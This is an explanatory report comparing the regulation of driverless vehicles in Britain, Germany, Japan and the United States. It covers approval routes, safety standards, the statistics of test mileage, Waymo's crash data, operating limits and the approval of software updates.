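Every authorised vehicle must also have an authorised self-driving entity, normally the maker or the software developer. The Secretary of State must be satisfied that this company is reputable, financially sound and competent to do the job. The company is responsible for how the vehicle drives for as long as the vehicle is in use, including after a sale. The US federal system has no equivalent role, though permit holders in California have a similar one.

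Finally, journeys with no user-in-charge need a licensed operator. For the shuttle, the software company could be the self-driving entity and the town's transport company the operator, or one company could take both roles. Keeping the roles separate in law makes sense because they require different abilities, and a good software developer may not know how to rescue passengers from a stalled shuttle.

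Most of this is not yet in operation. The government cannot authorise vehicles or license operators until detailed regulations are in place. It finished collecting evidence on them in March 2026 but had not published a response by late July, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. It plans to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

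New advertising rules will apply earlier, from 7 January 2027. They reserve eight terms, including "driverless" and "self-driving", for vehicles authorised under the Act or listed under a 2018 law. Companies will no longer be able to market a car that has only a driver assistance system to the British public as self-driving, however advanced the system is.

### The permit that is already available

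Part 5 of the Act, which covers permits for automated passenger services, has been in force since 15 May 2026, except for section 84 and some provisions of section 89. The minister signed the order for this on 20 April, according to the Digital Policy Alert database. Applications for the government's pilot scheme opened on 22 May.

The permit can come before the rest of the system because the Act's definition of an automated passenger service includes a service that uses vehicles in a trial to develop vehicles that can travel autonomously. An operator can therefore get a permit for a vehicle that has not passed the self-driving test and has no authorised self-driving entity.

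The permit also exempts the service it covers from some of Britain's taxi, private hire and bus laws, which assume there is a driver to license. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, which also runs Britain's driving tests, administers the scheme for the Secretary of State.

The national government cannot grant some permits without local consent. Taxi-like services need it. Bus-like services need the consent of the body in charge of the local bus network, but only where that body awards routes by franchise. German municipalities have a weaker right, since they are only consulted.

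A vehicle also needs a vehicle special order if it or its planned use would break the general British rules on how vehicles are built and used, for example because it lacks conventional controls. The Secretary of State grants this exemption under the Road Traffic Act 1988. It resembles the exemption that Zoox obtained from NHTSA. A passenger permit does not replace it, because the permit only deals with the laws on taxis, private hire and buses.

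To run the hospital shuttle in a British town this winter, an operator would need a passenger permit and, if the town had a franchised bus network, local consent. It would also need a special order if the shuttle had no steering wheel. Once the rest of the Act applies, the vehicle will need authorisation and the operator will need a licence.

### Why London's first service has a driver

Uber and the British company Wayve began offering rides in London on 3 September 2026, in electric Ford cars driven by Wayve's software. According to *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London* (Nordqvist, 2026), a customer who orders a normal Uber may be matched with one of these cars at no extra cost and can switch to a conventional car before pickup. The cars do not serve the airports.

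The companies did not use the new permit. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, the category that covers ordinary Uber cars. Under the older private hire law, a licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to intervene, and remain legally responsible throughout the journey. The cars are therefore not driverless in the sense used here and would not count as travelling autonomously under the 2024 Act.

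The older route was quicker because TfL could approve the service alone. In August, TfL allowed up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). The permit route also requires a decision from the national government, and no operator had completed even its first stage in London when the service opened. An Uber executive said the process for removing the driver was "still playing out" and that it was unclear how long it would take, according to the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026). Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu are also preparing services in the city.

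TfL's consent could become the harder approval to get. TfL has said it will publish guidance on how it will decide, but it had set no date by October, according to the London Assembly's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). Until the guidance is published, applicants have to guess what TfL will require. The industry association techUK (2026) urged London in July to approve such services.

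The Assembly's transport committee wants TfL to license driverless services itself, as it does taxis. TfL now has no say when the government permits tests on London's roads, and a consent gives it only one chance to influence a service. Committee members worry about congestion, delays to buses and the lack of wheelchair access in the vehicles now on trial. They also heard from Jeff Tumlin, who headed San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there. He questioned the operators' safety claims, and the committee was not convinced that results from American cities would carry over to London.

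The committee's case is strong on buses and wheelchair access, where TfL knows more than a national agency and San Francisco had no veto. It is weaker on software safety, because TfL would have to repeat a technical examination that the national government is better equipped to do, and other cities could demand the same. TfL could still check whether the evidence covers London's conditions, such as its narrow streets.

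No permit for a driverless passenger service in Britain appears to have been granted by early December 2026.

### The four countries side by side

The table lists the main approvals in the order an applicant meets them. It leaves out the ordinary passenger transport licences that Germany, Japan and Texas also require for paid rides.

| Country | Body | What it approves | Stage | Status in December 2026 |
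|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | KBA | Vehicle design | First | In force |
| Germany | Authority chosen by each state | Operating area | Second | In force |
| Germany | Registration office | Individual vehicle | Third | In force |
| Japan | Transport ministry | Automated driving system and its operating conditions | First | In force |
| Japan | Prefectural public safety commission | Operator's plan for a named route | Second | In force |
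| United States (federal) | NHTSA | Nothing in advance, unless the design needs an exemption | Before sale | In force; first commercial robotaxi exemption in July 2026 |
| United States (California) | DMV | Manufacturer's testing with a driver, driverless testing and deployment | Three permits in a fixed order | In force; new rules since April 2026, some phased in |
| United States (California) | Public Utilities Commission | Carrying paying passengers | After the matching DMV permit | In force |
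| United States (Texas) | Department of Motor Vehicles | Company's commercial operation without a driver | Before service begins | Enforceable since 28 May 2026 |
| Britain | Secretary of State, with local consent where required | Passenger service, including trials | Interim route, open now | In force since 15 May 2026; no permit known |
| Britain | Secretary of State | Vehicle, together with its self-driving entity | First stage of the full system | Awaiting regulations; planned for 2027 |
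| Britain | Licensing body under future regulations | Operator of journeys with no user-in-charge | Second stage of the full system | Awaiting regulations; planned for 2027 |

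## How safe must the vehicle be, and what counts as proof?

Britain compares a driverless vehicle with a good human driver, Germany lists what the vehicle must be able to do, Japan rules out a certain class of accident, and California demands test miles and a written argument. None of them sets a maximum number of crashes or deaths per mile. Serious crashes are so rare that no practical test could record enough of them to check such a limit before the vehicle goes into service.

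### Britain: a careful and competent driver

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. The Department for Transport published draft principles in its consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (June 2026). The Act allows a higher standard, but the draft only requires vehicles to match the careful and competent driver. That is still a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or distracted.

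When an earlier government proposed the same standard, 56% of respondents agreed and 39% did not. Some wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that vehicles could meet even this one. The department now argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that can be measured. It also says that one would probably add to what international rules require of manufacturers, and so delay the vehicles and their safety benefits.

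In short, the ten draft principles say that a self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
2. stay under control at all times;
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards;
4. adapt to the road and the weather;
5. behave predictably;
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group;
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk;
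8. interact safely with the emergency services;
9. drive itself only within its design limits;
10. suit the territory where it operates.

Most of these describe behaviour that an examiner could watch for. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and its sister agency for type approval have already adapted the human driving test's assessment framework for automated vehicles, and intend to use it first for pilot services that need a vehicle special order. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a similar method for automated lane keeping. It defines a careful and competent driver as someone who drives well enough to enter training as a driving examiner.

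The department assumes that if vehicles show these behaviours, they will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. This kind of inference works fairly well for people. An examiner who sees a learner give way to one cyclist can expect the learner to recognise the next one. The inference is less certain for software, which might handle a thousand cyclists correctly and then fail to recognise one carrying a ladder. A behavioural test for software therefore has to cover many more variations than a 40-minute drive with an examiner.

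### Germany and Japan: abilities and avoidable accidents

Section 1e of the German Road Traffic Act lists technical abilities the vehicle must have, and does not mention a human driver as a benchmark. The vehicle must drive without anyone intervening, obey the traffic rules, detect its own limits and reach the minimal risk condition when it cannot continue. It must also have a system for avoiding accidents. If harm is unavoidable, that system must put human life first, and it may not weigh one person's life against another's based on personal characteristics such as age or sex.

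An engineer can check such a list item by item, which suits type approval. But a vehicle could have every ability on the list and still use some of them less reliably than a human would. In Germany, KBA's general judgement of danger partly makes up for this, though only the state authority, when it approves the route, explicitly compares the risk with that of existing traffic.

Japan's transport ministry said in its 2018 guidelines that automated driving systems should cause no injury accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For example, it is foreseeable that a child might run out from behind a parked van, but whether the accident is preventable depends on how far the vehicle is from the child and whose reactions are used as the standard.

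Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 30 km/h and the child appears 12 metres ahead. A driver who starts braking hard after 0.75 seconds stops in about 11 metres, and the child is unhurt. A driver who needs a full second takes more than 13 metres and hits the child. Whether the accident counts as preventable depends on which driver is the standard, so the Japanese test also needs an imagined human driver.

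IATSS, a Japanese research association for traffic safety, warns in its guidelines that the "competent and careful driver" varies from case to case and is not a clear standard on its own. In its view, what the phrase means for a particular accident becomes certain only after someone has examined the circumstances in detail. Participants in the British government's workshops also found the phrase somewhat ambiguous, though they could readily describe how such a person drives.

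### What 50,000 miles can show

California sets a minimum number of test miles rather than a numerical safety standard. According to the California DMV, a company must complete 50,000 miles with a light vehicle, or 500,000 with a heavy one, in each of the two testing stages before deployment.

Suppose a vehicle fails at random, at an average rate of *r* failures per mile. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a failure is e^(−*rn*). If it does drive *n* miles without a failure, we can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this probability is below 5%. The probability is 5% when *rn* is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

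For 50,000 clean miles, the bound is 3/50,000, or one failure in about 16,700 miles. For 500,000 miles, it is one in about 167,000. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, counted police-reported crashes in four urban areas, excluding freeways. Human drivers there had 4.06 such crashes per million miles, or one in about 246,000 miles, a lower rate than either bound. A vehicle that crashed five times as often would still have a better than one in three chance of completing 50,000 miles without such a crash.

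The rarer the event, the more clean miles it takes to show that a vehicle is at least as safe as human drivers:

| Event | Human rate | Clean miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crash | 4.06 per million miles | About 740,000 |
| Injury crash | 1.49 per million miles | About 2 million |
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | About 275 million |

The last row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the human death rate for 2022 at about 1.34 per 100 million miles, higher than the rate used in the 2016 paper. This lowers the requirement with no deaths to roughly 224 million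 miles, still far beyond any test programme. Bruce Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* cites the 2016 paper's argument that side-by-side comparisons with human drivers will not be enough and that other metrics are needed.

The formula also assumes that the vehicle, its software and the roads stay the same throughout, which is rarely true of a vehicle in development. California's mileage requirement is therefore best seen as an entry condition. It keeps out companies with almost no experience and gives the DMV some records to examine, but most of the evidence that a vehicle is safe has to come from elsewhere.

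### Why Britain set no numerical target

Respondents had suggested that Britain set a numerical target, such as a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The department declined, mainly because showing that a vehicle meets such a target takes a lot of evidence, and British trials are small. If the 15 supervised cars that TfL has allowed in London each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover about 550,000 miles a year and take about 500 years to reach 275 million.

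The department had two further reasons. A fair local benchmark is hard to build, because risk differs between types of road and some British police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures also arrive too late, because the minister has to decide on a vehicle before it has been used on a large scale.

These reasons are convincing for deaths and serious injuries, and for the decision before launch, but they are weaker for common events after launch. A fleet of a few hundred cars could cover several million miles in a few months, enough to compare its rate of minor crashes with a benchmark. The Act already requires the minister to assess every year how safely authorised vehicles drive, so the government could add a numerical standard at that stage without changing the test for authorisation.

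### How a safety case works

When miles driven cannot prove that a vehicle is safe, regulators increasingly ask for a safety case. This is a structured argument in which the maker starts with a broad claim, such as "this vehicle poses no unreasonable risk", and divides it into narrower claims until it can support each one with evidence. California requires the case to cover hardware, software and operations, including things like staff training.

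An invented fragment for the hospital shuttle, whose maker designed it for visibility of at least 100 metres, could look like this:

- **Claim:** Fog does not make the shuttle unreasonably dangerous to people on the road.
- **Argument:** The shuttle notices when visibility falls below 100 metres, and it can then stop within the distance it can still see.
- **Evidence on noticing:** In 300 runs in a fog chamber, the shuttle recognised the fog every time.
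- **Evidence on stopping:** On a test track at 40 km/h, with a half-second delay and gentle braking, the shuttle stopped in 26 metres. That is well within the 50 metres of visibility on a typical foggy morning.

The assessor looks for gaps in the evidence. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 runs without a failure show only that the shuttle misses fog less than once in 100 times. If the town has 30 foggy mornings a year, the shuttle could still miss the fog on one of them about every three years. The fog in the test chamber may also differ from the fog by the river, and the sensors may have been cleaner during the tests than they would be in February.

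A more serious gap in the argument is that the shuttle needs 26 metres to stop but could enter a dense fog bank where it can see only 20 metres. The maker then has to change the design, perhaps by making the shuttle brake harder or slow down earlier, and add a matching claim and new tests.

A mileage total would probably not have exposed this problem, because the test vehicle might never have driven into such a fog bank. A safety case lets engineers reason about rare situations and test them deliberately. It also requires the maker to write down assumptions that an outsider can challenge.

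The main weakness of a safety case is that the company writing it wants a particular conclusion. A regulator without enough engineers, or without access to the test data, may end up judging how well the document is written. The method also doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable, so somebody still has to decide whether failing to detect fog once in three years is "unreasonable".

### What the UN regulation adds

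Many countries take their technical rules for vehicles from a United Nations forum in Geneva. In June 2026 the forum voted for its first rules on vehicles that do all the driving themselves. Under these rules, a vehicle must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, and its maker must submit a safety case. The rules contain no single performance number, as the law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

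They also require an examination of the company as well as the vehicle. An auditor must check the maker's safety management system, meaning its procedures for finding hazards, deciding when software is ready and dealing with problems, over the whole life of the product. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the maker must show that its test environments, including simulations, are credible. After launch, it must monitor how the vehicles perform and report the results, and the vehicles must store safety-relevant data.

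If no test before launch can establish how rare the worst failures are, it matters a great deal whether the company will notice early signs of them later. Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. An audit could find excellent procedures at a company whose vehicle drives badly, so the regulation also requires track tests and real-world tests.

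Its legal status is easy to misread, because there were two votes on identical rules:

- Under a 1958 agreement, whose members include Germany, Japan and Britain, the rules become a UN regulation with mutual recognition. Countries that apply it accept one another's approvals.
- Under a 1998 agreement, which includes the United States and China, they become a "global technical regulation" without mutual recognition. Members may write it into their own law, as Connected Automated Driving, a European information site, explains.

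The first version of the regulation has not yet taken effect. Governments have six months to object, according to the formal notice the United Nations (2026) sent them on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027, rather than within about a month of the vote as UN News expected. The secretary of the responsible working party also named January as the target and said a few manufacturers were "already in the starting blocks", CTV News reported.

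Mutual recognition makes differences between authorities more important. In May 2026, Britain proposed explanatory text under which each maker would explain how it applies the "competent and careful" standard. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would accept both comparison with a modelled reference driver and assessment of behaviours. This flexibility is sensible while nobody knows which method is better. But if one country's authority accepted weak evidence, the vehicle could be sold in the others without another technical examination. In Britain, the vehicle would also have to pass the minister's self-driving test, which might catch the problem. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, called the UN rules a beginning, not a definitive validation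 of the technology.

### The largest record on the road

Waymo has published the largest record of driverless driving. Its vehicles covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo calculates that they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. It estimates a 95% reduction in crashes that caused a serious injury or a death.

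Waymo divides the injury crashes it must report to NHTSA, whoever was at fault, by its driverless miles, which gives 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmark of 3.77 comes from police reports and traffic counts in the same areas, and covers only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, Waymo also weights the benchmark towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

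Many people never report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are missing from the data and raises the human benchmark accordingly. The 32% is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 74%, but Waymo's rate would still be well below the human rate.

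Waymo produced the analysis itself, using methods from its own researchers' peer-reviewed papers, and it publishes the underlying data. The IIHS study is an independent check, though it relies on Waymo's mileage figures. Teoh and colleagues read several companies' crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of the 736 incidents met that standard. Over about 50 million driverless miles up to the end of 2024, Waymo's vehicles had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes.

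The two studies agree less on individual cities. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS's is 1.27. Waymo's figure includes the adjustment for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars drive. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's own count for its cars is 0.67, which is 47% below even the lower benchmark. That comparison is unfair to Waymo because its count includes very minor injuries. The evidence that its cars crash less is strong, but how much less depends on the benchmark.

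Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes IIHS counted had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbag deployed also fell by 82%. That is a good answer, but it does not measure the effect on injuries.

A harder objection, made by Streetsblog USA (2026), is that the human-driver bar is far too low. The benchmark describes people as they actually drive, including those who are drunk or looking at a phone, and Teoh and colleagues stress that beating it does not make a vehicle "safe". The benchmark also differs from the British standard. Waymo does compare its software with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive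 in that condition. Britain's tenth principle would also require the human drivers in the comparison to be representative of British drivers.

It is still unclear whether Waymo's vehicles have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to test deaths separately. IIHS found no fatal Waymo crashes in the 50 million miles it studied, but at the human rate in its data we would expect only about one. Average human drivers would have had roughly a one in three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

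The figures also leave out freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened. They don't count harm without a collision either. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), two former safety managers at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything, for example if a passenger is dropped off in a dangerous place.

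Other companies cannot rely on Waymo's results either. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports to NHTSA, and its results broadly agree with Waymo's studies. But because it lacks mileage data, it compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven vehicles have, and cannot show how often any company's vehicles crash. Only Waymo provides its mileage voluntarily, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). California's new rules require companies to report mileage, so researchers may eventually be able to compare the crash rates of Waymo's competitors there with those of human drivers.

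## Where may the vehicle drive, and does the approval survive a software update?

A test result is reliable only for conditions like those of the test, so every approval limits where and when the vehicle may drive itself. The maker declares what the vehicle can handle, and an authority decides how much of that to allow. Germany, Japan, California and Britain differ in how they set these limits and in how much a company may change afterwards without seeking approval again.

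### From a two-kilometre path to a whole city

German and Japanese approvals tie the vehicle to particular roads. In Germany, using the autonomous function outside the approved operating area is a regulatory offence. The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* also requires the state authority to revoke the area approval if it learns of this. The wording makes no exception for a shuttle that overshoots the boundary by a few metres.

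The electric carts of Eiheiji have some of the tightest limits. They follow a guide wire for about two kilometres at no more than 12 km/h and may not run at night or in bad weather. Tada reports in *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving* that an earlier level 3 approval for the same path also ruled out frozen road surfaces.

Limiting a private car to a set route makes little sense, because its owner may want to drive anywhere. The Japanese ministry therefore limited a level 3 car, which still needed a driver, by traffic and type of road. According to Tada, the automated driving system could start only on expressways and similar roads, at less than 30 km/h, and then had to stay at or below about 50 km/h. It was in effect a system for traffic jams, and the ministry excluded places such as sharp curves and toll gates.

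California lets the company propose its own limits. The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the application to name the operational design domain and any weather, traffic or roads that the vehicle cannot handle reliably. The company must certify that the vehicle is designed to be incapable of driving itself outside that domain. It must also send local authorities a list of the public roads it will use, with days and times. Driverless trucks also may not use local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots and warehouses.

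Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes place and circumstances part of the self-driving test, so the same car could pass for motorways but fail for town centres. Each authorisation must specify where and in what circumstances the vehicle passes, and how a person switches the self-driving feature on and off.

A list of permitted roads is easy to enforce, since a police officer can see that a shuttle is on the wrong street. Weather limits are harder to enforce because an officer cannot easily tell whether rain is too heavy for the vehicle's sensors. The authorities depend largely on the vehicle to detect when it has reached the limit, and on the company's data to show whether it did so.

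### How the vehicle finds the edge

A fixed boundary is relatively easy to detect. The invented hospital shuttle can compare its position with a stored map of its route. It needs 26 metres to stop from 40 km/h, so at that speed the software must start braking at least 26 metres before the approved road ends, and earlier if the last safe bay is before the end. Detection is even simpler at Eiheiji, where the system may run only while the cart can detect the guide wire's magnetic field.

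Bad weather has no such boundary, and it can weaken the sensors that the vehicle needs to detect it. California requires the company to explain how its vehicle recognises weather in which it has to stop. The German ordinance requires the vehicle to monitor its own equipment continuously, and allows examiners to cause faults or take the vehicle outside its intended surroundings to see how it reacts. These tests are valuable because a vehicle might drive well for months within its limits and still fail to detect when it leaves them.

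According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, the German Act requires a vehicle that has reached the minimal risk condition to send the technical supervisor data about the situation and suggest possible manoeuvres, such as driving around a parked lorry. The vehicle must not carry out a manoeuvre ordered by the supervisor if it would endanger people. In California, the company must continuously monitor the vehicle and its communication link, using a redundant network, and explain what happens if the link fails.

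### When stopping is itself dangerous

When a driverless vehicle has to stop, German law requires it to do so in the safest possible place, with due regard to the traffic, and not, for example, in the middle lane of a motorway or outside a fire station. If the vehicle has a defect, it must use an emergency driving function, which may move it only at walking pace with its hazard lights on.

That works in a town, where the shuttle can drive slowly into the next bus bay, but badly on a motorway. At 5 km/h, a vehicle takes 72 seconds to cover the 100 metres to a lay-by. In a lane carrying 1,500 vehicles an hour, about 30 would come up behind it in that time, some at more than 100 km/h. California sets no such speed and instead requires the company to describe how the vehicle will move a safe distance from the traffic lanes "to the extent practicable", and how it can keep driving until it reaches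 a place for a controlled stop. This suits motorways better, but it leaves the company to propose what is practicable.

German rules give the shuttle two duties that can conflict. It must recognise an ambulance and respond with a suitable manoeuvre, but it must also stop if its radio link to the supervisor fails. Suppose the link fails in a narrow street beside the hospital while an ambulance is waiting behind it. If the shuttle has no steering wheel or pedals, it may leave this stopped state, called the minimal risk condition, only when the supervisor initiates the move, and the supervisor cannot reach it by radio.

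Someone then has to go to the shuttle. The ordinance allows a person standing within six metres to steer it at walking pace with a remote control. It also requires a stopped vehicle that endangers traffic to leave the road without delay, and lets the supervisor postpone the usual investigation until afterwards. These rules are sensible but don't help the patient in the ambulance if the nearest person with a remote control is 20 minutes away.

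California tries to shorten the wait by giving emergency crews more control. For light driverless vehicles, the company's remote staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let an emergency official move it, or move it as the official directs. If the vehicle has an override system, police and firefighters must be able to use it, and the company must train them. An override on the vehicle itself is particularly useful because it could still work if the radio link fails.

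Stopping remains a reasonable default, because a vehicle that can no longer perceive its surroundings properly is also poorly equipped to judge whether driving on would be safer. But an examiner should check where the vehicle stops and how quickly someone can move it, as well as whether it stops.

### Limits that change by the hour

A safe road can become dangerous within hours, for example because of a gas leak. Since July 2026, California has required companies with light driverless vehicles to accept "emergency geofencing messages", electronic orders from emergency officials that close an area to their fleets. A company must be ready to accept these messages within 30 business days after an official gives notice that they want to use the system.

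A company that receives a message has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies to the company's instruction, and a car already inside the area may need longer to get out. If fire hoses block the street, the car may be unable to leave, which is one reason crews also need a way to move it. According to the California DMV, if a vehicle violates the restriction, the company can lose part of its permit or face a suspension, depending on the circumstances.

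The closure lasts as long as the official specifies, and the official can extend it. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* records objections that the draft rules went beyond the 2024 statute they are based on. The DMV then changed its definition of the closed area to match the statute.

The German ordinance deals with such events mainly by requiring the vehicle to recognise police officers' signals and temporary changes to the road, such as roadworks. A German officer can therefore stop one shuttle at the scene, while a Californian official can redirect hundreds of cars before they arrive. A city with many robotaxis would benefit from both methods, because the Californian one depends on a working data link and the German one on software that understands a person waving in the road.

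For longer disruptions, the German authority can suspend an area approval until the road meets the vehicle's technical requirements again. The operator can avoid the suspension by proving that the service is still safe. California's DMV can restrict a permit by area, type of road, weather, hours or number of vehicles, or require the company to put a person back in the car. It can do so immediately if there is an imminent hazard.

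### Which changes need permission?

A driverless vehicle may receive new software many times a year. If every update needed full approval, vehicles could keep driving with a known fault while the fix awaited approval. But if updates needed no approval at all, the vehicle on the road would soon differ from the one the authority examined.

UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and Japan apply to vehicles of all kinds, covers software updates. It requires the maker to run a software update management system (SUMS). Before each release, the maker must determine and record whether the update affects anything an authority has approved. If it does, the maker must have the approval extended before sending out the update; otherwise, it may release the update on its own responsibility. If installation fails, the vehicle must be able to return to the previous version or reach a safe state.

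The authority checks the maker's procedure and relies on the maker to classify updates. This saves a lot of work, but a maker that wrongly classifies an update as harmless may never submit it to the authority.

Tada notes that Japan set up its own licensing system for wireless updates in November 2020. A company needs the transport ministry's permission to send out an update that changes an approved function, such as the automated driving system. The ministry considers whether the company can manage updates properly and whether the updated vehicle will still meet the safety standards.

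The German ordinance has a stricter rule for driverless vehicles. KBA must consent to any change made after approval before the changed vehicle is used. The rule has no exception for small or urgent changes, so as worded it covers even a one-line code fix. KBA can demand access to the software and algorithms, which helps it find changes a maker has not declared. It must revoke the approval if an unauthorised change means the vehicle no longer meets the approval's conditions.

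California instead lists seven changes that need an amended permit:

- a different level of automation;
- a new type of road;
- a top speed more than 15 mph above the approved one;
- a new geographic area;
- the removal of a restriction, such as a ban on driving in fog;
- a new make or model of vehicle;
- different days or hours of service.

The table compares how the two regimes treat some typical changes.

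| Change | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway driving | KBA approves the changed vehicle, and the road authorities approve the larger area | DMV approves first |
| Different service hours | Keeper notifies the area authority, unless the approval itself fixes the hours | DMV approves first |
| New remote staff | Keeper notifies the area authority without delay | Company notifies the DMV within 10 business days |
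| Retrained driving software, with the same roads, speeds and hours | KBA approves first | On neither the approval list nor the notice list |

For many software updates in California, the company only has to keep the promises it made in its application. There it certifies that it will update the software when safety requires it, and that it has a process for keeping its maps current. If the car is privately owned, the company must block self-driving until the car has the latest safety and map updates. California's rules push companies to update quickly, whereas the German rule makes them wait.

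California's list requires an amendment for some harmless changes but not for some serious ones. A company approved for 35 mph could raise its speed to 50 mph without an amendment, although the energy in a crash would about double. A company that wants to start an hour earlier on Sundays has to apply for one, and every such application for an ordinary light vehicle requires 25,000 test miles. Covington warns that companies may need to allow time for regulatory approval when they make operational or technical changes.

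### Adding the motorway

Suppose a robotaxi is approved to drive on town streets at up to 50 km/h (about 30 mph), and its maker has written an update that would let it take the motorway to the airport at 105 km/h (about 65 mph).

In Germany, the maker would first test the update with a safety driver under a test permit, then ask KBA to approve the changed vehicle. The documents behind the original approval describe town driving, so the maker would have to extend its hazard analysis and test scenarios to cover situations such as merging at speed and debris in a fast lane. If the motorway function was already in the car but switched off, the maker would still need KBA's approval to activate it.

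Even with KBA's consent, the keeper would have to apply to add the motorway to the operating area. The federal motorway company and the state authority would each decide on their own roads. If the motorway company refused, the robotaxi could not drive on the motorway, even though KBA had approved its ability to do so.

In California, the update would add a new type of road, motorways, and raise the top speed by more than 15 mph, either of which would require a permit amendment. So would adding the airport, if it lies outside the approved area. The company would pay $3,275 and submit an updated safety case, with data from road tests or simulation. It would also have to notify the local authorities of the new roads. For a driverless car, the DMV could not approve the change until 30 days after notifying the public. It would then apply the same "unreasonable risk" test as for the original permit.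 No separate road authority would have to approve the route.

The 25,000 test miles would be weak evidence for the new road. By the 3/*n* rule, 25,000 miles without a failure rule out only failure rates above one in about 8,300 miles. The company must drive these miles "throughout the intended operational design domain", but need not drive any set share of them on motorways. If a quarter were on motorways, they would rule out only motorway failure rates above one in about 2,100 miles.

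Both procedures treat motorway driving as a new ability that the old approval does not cover. The German procedure is slower because more bodies have to agree, but one of them manages the motorway and knows where the hard shoulder ends. In California, a company could prepare one application for many roads.

Britain has not yet written its detailed rules on updates. The UK Parliament's Act gives the authorised self-driving entity general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to pass the self-driving test. The minister may change an authorisation only if he or she could grant the changed version as a new authorisation. A British robotaxi would therefore have to pass the test for motorways before the minister could add them to its authorisation.

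### What a new round of tests can miss

The motorway update is clearly a big change. An update that doesn't change where, when or how fast the vehicle drives can be harder to judge, because much of a modern driving system consists of neural networks. Engineers train these networks on examples instead of writing their rules line by line, and the training adjusts millions of numbers that determine what the network recognises.

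Suppose the robotaxi sometimes fails to recognise a cyclist carrying a ladder. The engineers retrain its neural network with pictures of such cyclists, and it now recognises them. But retraining changes weights that the network also uses to recognise pedestrians with umbrellas, so it may have become slightly worse at detecting those pedestrians. Engineers can often trace which other functions a change to conventional code could affect, but with a network they mostly have to test to find out.

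Tests can cover only a sample of the situations the vehicle will meet. A new version might pass all 10,000 scenarios in the maker's catalogue. Even if the catalogue is a fair sample of real traffic, this rules out only failure rates above about 3 in 10,000. A fleet of 500 cars that each met 1,000 comparable situations a day could still fail up to 150 times a day. Most of those failures might be harmless, such as braking a little late for someone far away, but the test result alone cannot show that.

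California's list would not cover this update, because the list is based on how the company uses the vehicle. Germany's rule would cover it, but KBA would then face the same statistical problem. The maker must show KBA, with data, that its test cases cover enough scenarios and conditions. This improves the choice of tests, but the sample is still incomplete.

A bad update could also spread a mistake to a whole fleet overnight, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects one car. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) cites an International Energy Agency forecast of up to three million robotaxis by 2035.

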